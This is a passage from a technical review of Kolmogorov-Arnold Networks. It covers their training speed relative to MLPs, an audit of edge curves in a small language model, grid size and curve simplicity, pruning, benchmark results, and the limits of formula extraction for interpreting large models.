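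That study's method could also supply targets. It generates data from a hidden sparse MLP and tests whether a new network of the same size can reproduce the MLP's behaviour. Using hidden sparse KANs as well would give each design some targets that favour it. Formulas chosen by people who have not seen the function library would form a neutral third group.

No single count of size is fair to both networks. A KAN with as many edges as an MLP has about eight times as many coefficients, so matching parameters instead leaves the MLP with many more connections to interpret. Researchers could match the networks both ways and report results at several sizes. Since every method being compared produces a formula, they could also count the operations and constants in each simplified formula, which would put all the methods on the same scale.

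The test would need many seeds. In the skyrmion study, the difference between 11 successes in 20 runs and 6 in 20 was not statistically significant. Researchers would need about 60 runs of each network for each target to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

It is easy to check exact recovery with algebra, but testing readability requires human readers. They could look at a network's plots or formula, without knowing which method produced it, and predict how the output changes when one input doubles. Their accuracy and speed would directly measure how much the visible curves help them understand the network. The networks should have about the same prediction error, so that a reader's mistake reflects the presentation and not a poor fit.

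## What happens in larger networks

As a KAN grows, it takes longer to train, there are more curves to inspect, and the formula that combines them gets longer. Faster software reduces only the training time.

### The cost of training

Liu and colleagues compared a KAN with an MLP on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The KAN, with shape [784,100,10] and $G=5$, took 436 seconds to train and classified 98.2% of the test images correctly. An MLP of the same shape took 8 seconds and reached 97.9%, a difference of about 30 of the 10,000 test images. Doubling the KAN's grid size added 96 seconds to its training time and left its accuracy unchanged.

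They gave two reasons for the slowness. The software builds each cubic bump in stages, from flat steps to triangles to parabolic pieces to cubic ones, and each stage has to wait for the one before. It also keeps adjusting the grids, which is slow with 784 inputs. In their tests on differential equations, they cut the training time considerably just by switching off the part of the software that handles symbols.

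Later measurements confirm that the bumps are the main problem. In *InKAN*, Mysore (2026) timed a layer with 784 inputs and 64 outputs and found that calculating the bumps took 91% of the time, so even eliminating that calculation would make the layer only about 11 times faster. *KANtize* (2026) puts the share at up to 98% and recommends looking up stored values instead of calculating them.

Mysore's own remedy is to write each bump as a sum of five cubed ramps, the identity that Southworth and colleagues used to turn a KAN into an MLP. A graphics processor can calculate all five at once. This method has an old numerical weakness. Far to the right of a bump, five large terms should cancel exactly, but rounding errors leave a remainder. The bumps at any point should add up to 1, but with $G=100$ the total was off by as much as 0.88. Mysore's code avoids this by moving any input beyond the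 end of a bump back to the end, where the bump is zero. The code calculated a layer's output 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as Efficient-KAN, an earlier attempt to speed up the original software. These timings exclude the backward calculations needed for training.

Other versions replace the splines. On an ordinary processor, *KANLib* (2026) took 32% less time than pykan when it used splines and 78% less when it used Gaussian bumps. Merin-Martinez, Mendez-Vazquez and Rodriguez-Tello (2026), in *LTBs-KAN*, report that a network that combines the two kinds of bump takes about two and a half times as long as an MLP to train on MNIST. FastKAN, which uses only Gaussian bumps, is nearly as fast as an MLP, but they say that it loses some performance.

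Some of the largest gains in speed come from giving up the separate curve on each connection. *FlashKAT* (2025) trains a KAN-based image network 72 to 86.5 times as fast as the previous version, but whole groups of connections share one function. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Pozdnyakov and Schwaller, 2025) uses functions of two variables stored in tables, so a finer grid adds no arithmetic. One of its layers still takes about eight times as long as an MLP layer of the same shape, but because each function is more flexible, a smaller network can do the same work. On data about distorted methane molecules, the lookup network processed more than ten times as many examples per second as an equally accurate MLP. Reading such a network would require interpreting surfaces instead of curves.

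In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced the MLPs inside a small language model with several kinds of KAN and reported the most detailed timings for language models.

| Network | Separate curve on each connection | Timing covers | Time relative to an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KAN on MNIST | Yes | Training | 53 times |
| Spline KAN in a language model | Yes | Training | 1.9 times |
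| Chebyshev polynomials in the same model | No | Training | 2.2 times |
| Ratios of polynomials in the same model | No | Training | 1.5 times |
| Tables of two-variable functions | No | Running one layer | About 8 times |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The language-model times include parts that are the same in every version, and the spline KAN had a very coarse grid and 15% fewer parameters than the MLP. When Alves and Vicente timed the replaced part alone on an Nvidia processor, the Chebyshev version took 5.5 times as long as the MLP, although it does almost the same amount of arithmetic. Programmers have spent decades speeding up the matrix multiplications in MLPs but only a few years speeding up KANs.

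The penalty has therefore fallen from about 50 times to between 1.5 and 10 times in most of these tests, which is still inconvenient but no longer rules out large KANs. Accuracy may be a greater concern. After ten passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mysore's spline KAN classified 45.2% of images correctly. An MLP with the same layer sizes classified 50.2% correctly with about one-ninth as many parameters.

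### An audit of 884,736 curves

A transformer alternates between attention blocks, which pass information between the words of a text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately and are normally small MLPs. For their main test of interpretability, Alves and Vicente replaced each feed-forward block with a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs. Each layer has 147,456 edge functions, so the model's six layers have 884,736. They trained the model on 57,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that answers in the character of a fish.

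Someone who looked at one curve per second for eight hours a day would need 31 days to see them all. Alves and Vicente used a program instead. It reconstructed every curve at 200 points and measured how active each one was and how far it departed from a straight line. The second measure is

$$\frac{\|f-f_{\text{line}}\|}{\|f\|}$$

where $f_{\text{line}}$ is the straight line that fits the curve $f$ best, and the double bars stand for typical size over the sampled range. A straight line scores 0, and $x^2$ between −1 and 1 scores 0.67. They counted an edge as nonlinear if it scored above 0.1.

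By this measure 87.8% of the edges were nonlinear, and only 0.4% were inactive. The figures were nearly identical when the audit was repeated with three seeds, and in five models trained on BabyLM, a collection of about ten million words, much of it speech addressed to children. The curves in a KAN therefore remain visible in a network of this size, and a program can measure all of them. But almost all of the edges were active, so removing the inactive ones would not leave a small network.

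The high share of nonlinear edges has little to do with what the model learned, since 88.7% of the edges in an untrained network were also nonlinear. The SiLU term helps explain this, because it scores about 0.23 on its own between −1 and 1, and scaling it does not change the score. An edge can therefore be classified as nonlinear before training begins.

Nonlinearity does not distinguish a KAN from an MLP either. Alves and Vicente varied one input to an MLP block at a time, held the others at zero and plotted one output. The median nonlinearity score was 0.268 for these curves and 0.281 for the KAN's edges. In their view, the KAN's advantage is that each of its curves is an exact part of the calculation that a researcher can delete or edit, whereas a curve plotted from an MLP holds only for the chosen values of the other inputs.

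### How the grid makes curves look simple

Alves and Vicente tried to match each of the 50 most active edges in every layer, 300 in total, with a simple formula (a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, a sigmoid, a tanh or $x\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$). The audit's most encouraging result came at grid size 2, where between 93% and 97% of these edges, depending on the run, had a match with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Alves and Vicente then trained the same model with finer grids.

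| Grid size | Loss on held-out text | Active edges with a simple match | Variation covered by four shared shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% | 75% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1% | 62% |

A cubic spline with two intervals consists of two cubic pieces that join smoothly at one point. It takes five numbers to specify, only one more than an ordinary cubic, so it is unsurprising that a cubic was the most common match. A spline with $G=5$ has four joins and one with $G=10$ has nine, so these splines can take many more shapes that no simple function fits.

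The last column comes from a method that looks for a few basic shapes that can be combined to form all the curves in a layer. At grid size 2, every edge function is already a combination of the same six functions (five bumps and the SiLU), so four shapes are bound to cover nearly everything. An untrained network also scored 99.9%.

In untrained networks with $G=2$, simple functions matched about 63% of the most active edges. Training on text raised this share by 30 percentage points or more, so most of the final share was present before training.

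Alves and Vicente treat the losses at grid sizes $G=2$, 5 and 10 as comparable, and conclude that extra flexibility, rather than poor training, made the curves complicated. This argument is reasonable for $G=5$ but less convincing for $G=10$, where the loss of 0.371 is higher than the 0.355 of the $G=2$ model with half its edges deleted. But the share of simple curves had already fallen sharply at $G=5$, so their conclusion does not depend on the finer grids.

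The coarse grid also gave the lowest loss, so there was arguably no reason to use a finer one. A coarse grid is a sensible way to keep curves simple, much like a sparsity penalty. But the researcher has then largely imposed the simplicity, so it would be a mistake to treat the cubics as a discovery about language.

### Pruning the language model

Alves and Vicente ranked all the edges by activity, set the least active ones to zero and measured the loss again. For comparison, they removed hidden nodes from the MLP version of the model. The table shows how much the loss rose in each case.

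| Share removed | KAN edges, least active | KAN edges, random | MLP nodes, least active | MLP nodes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

Removing 20% to 25% of the KAN's edges raised its loss by less than 0.005. An increase of that size means the model gives the correct next piece of text about 0.5% less probability on average. Removing random edges raised the loss far more, so the activity score clearly identifies edges that matter little.

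The MLP tolerated nearly as much pruning, so the KAN's result is not special. The small difference between them is also hard to interpret. The KAN was pruned more finely, because deleting an edge removes a single curve, while deleting an MLP node removes hundreds of weights. And up to 30%, removing random MLP nodes did slightly less harm than removing the least active ones, which suggests that activity is a poor guide to which nodes are unnecessary. Ranking nodes by the size of their weights was even worse beyond 20%. The MLP might well tolerate more pruning than the KAN if its nodes were chosen by a better method.

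The number of edges that remain matters more to a reader than the number deleted, and deleting a quarter of them leaves 663,552. In the small demonstrations, pruning cut 15 edges to three, few enough for a person to name. The training settings that Alves and Vicente list do not include a sparsity penalty, and they did not retrain the model after pruning. A determined effort could therefore probably remove many more edges, but it would have to remove about 99.9% of them to leave fewer than a thousand.

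### How well the models predict

Researchers might accept a slower network if it predicted better or was easier to understand. Alves and Vicente tested prediction on BabyLM with four designs, each with about 13.8 million parameters and run with ten seeds. GELU and SwiGLU are standard feed-forward blocks without KAN functions. BLiMP measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

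| Feed-forward block | Loss on held-out text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| MLP with GELU | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The two KAN designs had a lower loss than the plain MLP, and with ten seeds the difference is well established. SwiGLU, which is not a KAN, had the lowest loss. The KANs' advantage over the MLP did not extend to grammar. The KAN that uses ratios of polynomials beat the MLP by 0.7 points on the main test, but the MLP scored highest on the supplement. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

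Both KAN designs in the table keep the MLP's ordinary weights and only replace its fixed nonlinear function with learned ones that groups of nodes share. The spline KAN, which has a separate curve on each connection, did worse. Its loss on BabyLM was about 0.25 higher than that of the leading designs, and it scored about 59% on a shorter version of BLiMP, compared with about 63% for those designs. Part of this gap may be due to size, because the spline layer lacks the wider hidden layer that the other designs have. The favourable results on prediction and on visibility therefore come from different networks.

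KANs also did worse in the larger runs. A KAN with 125 million parameters, in which a tiny MLP computed the function on each edge, reached a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, against 16.58 for an ordinary transformer of about the same size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. At 286 million parameters, the better of two KANs that used ratios of polynomials needed 0.890 bits to encode each byte of text, while a SwiGLU model needed 0.846 and processed text about 75% faster. Training the KAN for twice as long, with gentler settings, lowered its figure to 0.862, which was still worse than the SwiGLU model's result after half as many steps.

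Each of these larger results comes from a single run, and Alves and Vicente rightly present them as warnings, not as proof that KANs cannot work at this scale. None of these experiments tested a large spline KAN. As in the matched comparisons on smaller tasks, better settings could change the outcome, but so far KANs have shown no gain in prediction to justify the extra computation.

### Why good fits do not make a readable formula

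If a cubic fitted every edge of the language model almost perfectly, each output of a KAN layer would be a sum of 384 cubics, each in a different variable, with 1,153 constants in total. The layer has 384 such outputs, and the model has six layers.

Liu and colleagues wrote the general formula for a deep KAN as a set of nested sums and called it "quite cumbersome", even with a symbol standing in for each curve. A formula's length depends on how it is written. Naming every hidden node keeps the number of curves at 884,736, but the result is just a list of the network's parts. Substituting each layer into the next, ignoring the attention blocks between them, would give one output a formula with about $384^6$, or three quadrillion, innermost curves.

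Algebra cannot be relied on to shorten the formula extracted from a larger network. In a small network, $\exp(\log x+\log y)$ simplifies to $xy$. But composing cubics through six layers generally gives a polynomial of degree $3^6=729$, and multiplying it out would make the formula longer. Length is already a problem with MNIST, where the score for each digit in a [784,100,10] KAN depends on 78,500 curves, which would need 314,000 constants after ordinary symbol fitting.

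The fitted formulas also have errors, which can be large relative to a sum of curves even when each curve is fitted well. An $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 10% of the curve's own variation. If two curves each vary by about 1 but nearly cancel, so that their sum varies by only 0.1, independent errors of this size give the sum an error of about 0.14, which is larger than its own variation. Later layers may amplify this error. Replacing all the curves with their fitted formulas and measuring the loss again would test the formulas more directly. Alves and Vicente fitted 300 of the edges, or 0.03%, and describe the fits as a check on smoothness that does not identify symbolic laws. As in small networks, several formulas may also fit the same curve equally well.

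Even an exact formula for a layer of a language model would not explain what its variables mean. In a physics problem, $v$ is known to be a speed before anyone trains a network, but the layer's inputs are 384 numbers that training produced, with no meanings known in advance. A reader who learns that output 17 contains the cube of input 203 still doesn't know what either number represents.

### KANs and the interpretation of large models

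The difficulty with unnamed variables is well known from ordinary networks. Many of their nodes are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as a punctuation mark and a topic. Fabian Ruehle, a physicist and co-author of the original KAN paper, describes KANs as neural networks that have undergone "a principled sparsification" in the abstract of a talk, *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. He says they have fewer parameters and fewer polysemantic nodes than ordinary networks, and that changing a parameter affects only a local region.

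Rewriting a KAN as an MLP shows one sense in which this is right. With $G=5$, each of a layer's 384 inputs feeds its own eight ramp nodes. An ordinary MLP would connect each of those 3,072 nodes to all 384 inputs, so at this stage the KAN has only 1/384 of the MLP's weights. This sparsity keeps the variables separate and makes the curves possible.

The next stage, however, is as dense as in any MLP. Each output adds up curves from all 384 inputs, and nothing in the design stops that sum from mixing unrelated meanings, so sparsity at one stage may only move the mixing to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such a case. Researchers used a special activation function to encourage each node to specialise. Many nodes did, but others kept several meanings at low strength, and a later rescaling step could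 amplify these again. The audit of the fish model examined the shapes of the edges but not what the nodes respond to, so it does not show whether KANs avoid this problem.

Ruehle proposes combining KANs with genetic search and a language model that suggests candidate formulas, to find compact expressions in data with many variables. This does not require interpreting a whole language model. The inputs in such data have names and a short formula may exist, so the task is much closer to those KANs have handled well.

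Barez and colleagues call KANs one of the most radical departures from standard network designs and an ambitious direction for interpretability. They list formula extraction as the main benefit. The main limitation they list is that nobody has convincingly shown that KANs work at the scale of large language models. The results of Alves and Vicente support that caution.

According to the survey, interpretable parts are only units of analysis, whether researchers find them after training or design them in from the start. A complete explanation must also show how the parts interact to produce a particular behaviour. This general point applies to KANs of any size. Leo Gao and colleagues have this kind of evidence for their sparse transformers, because they deleted parts to check that the small circuit for each task was both necessary and sufficient. Larger sparse models balanced ability and interpretability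 better, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

Researchers could run the same test on a KAN by choosing one task, such as closing a quotation mark, deleting every edge the model doesn't need for it, and counting the edges that remain. If only a few dozen remained, their curves might be readable even if the full model had hundreds of thousands. Activity scores could help researchers choose which edges to delete first, but as Alves and Vicente acknowledge, only further interventions could show which edges cause a given behaviour.
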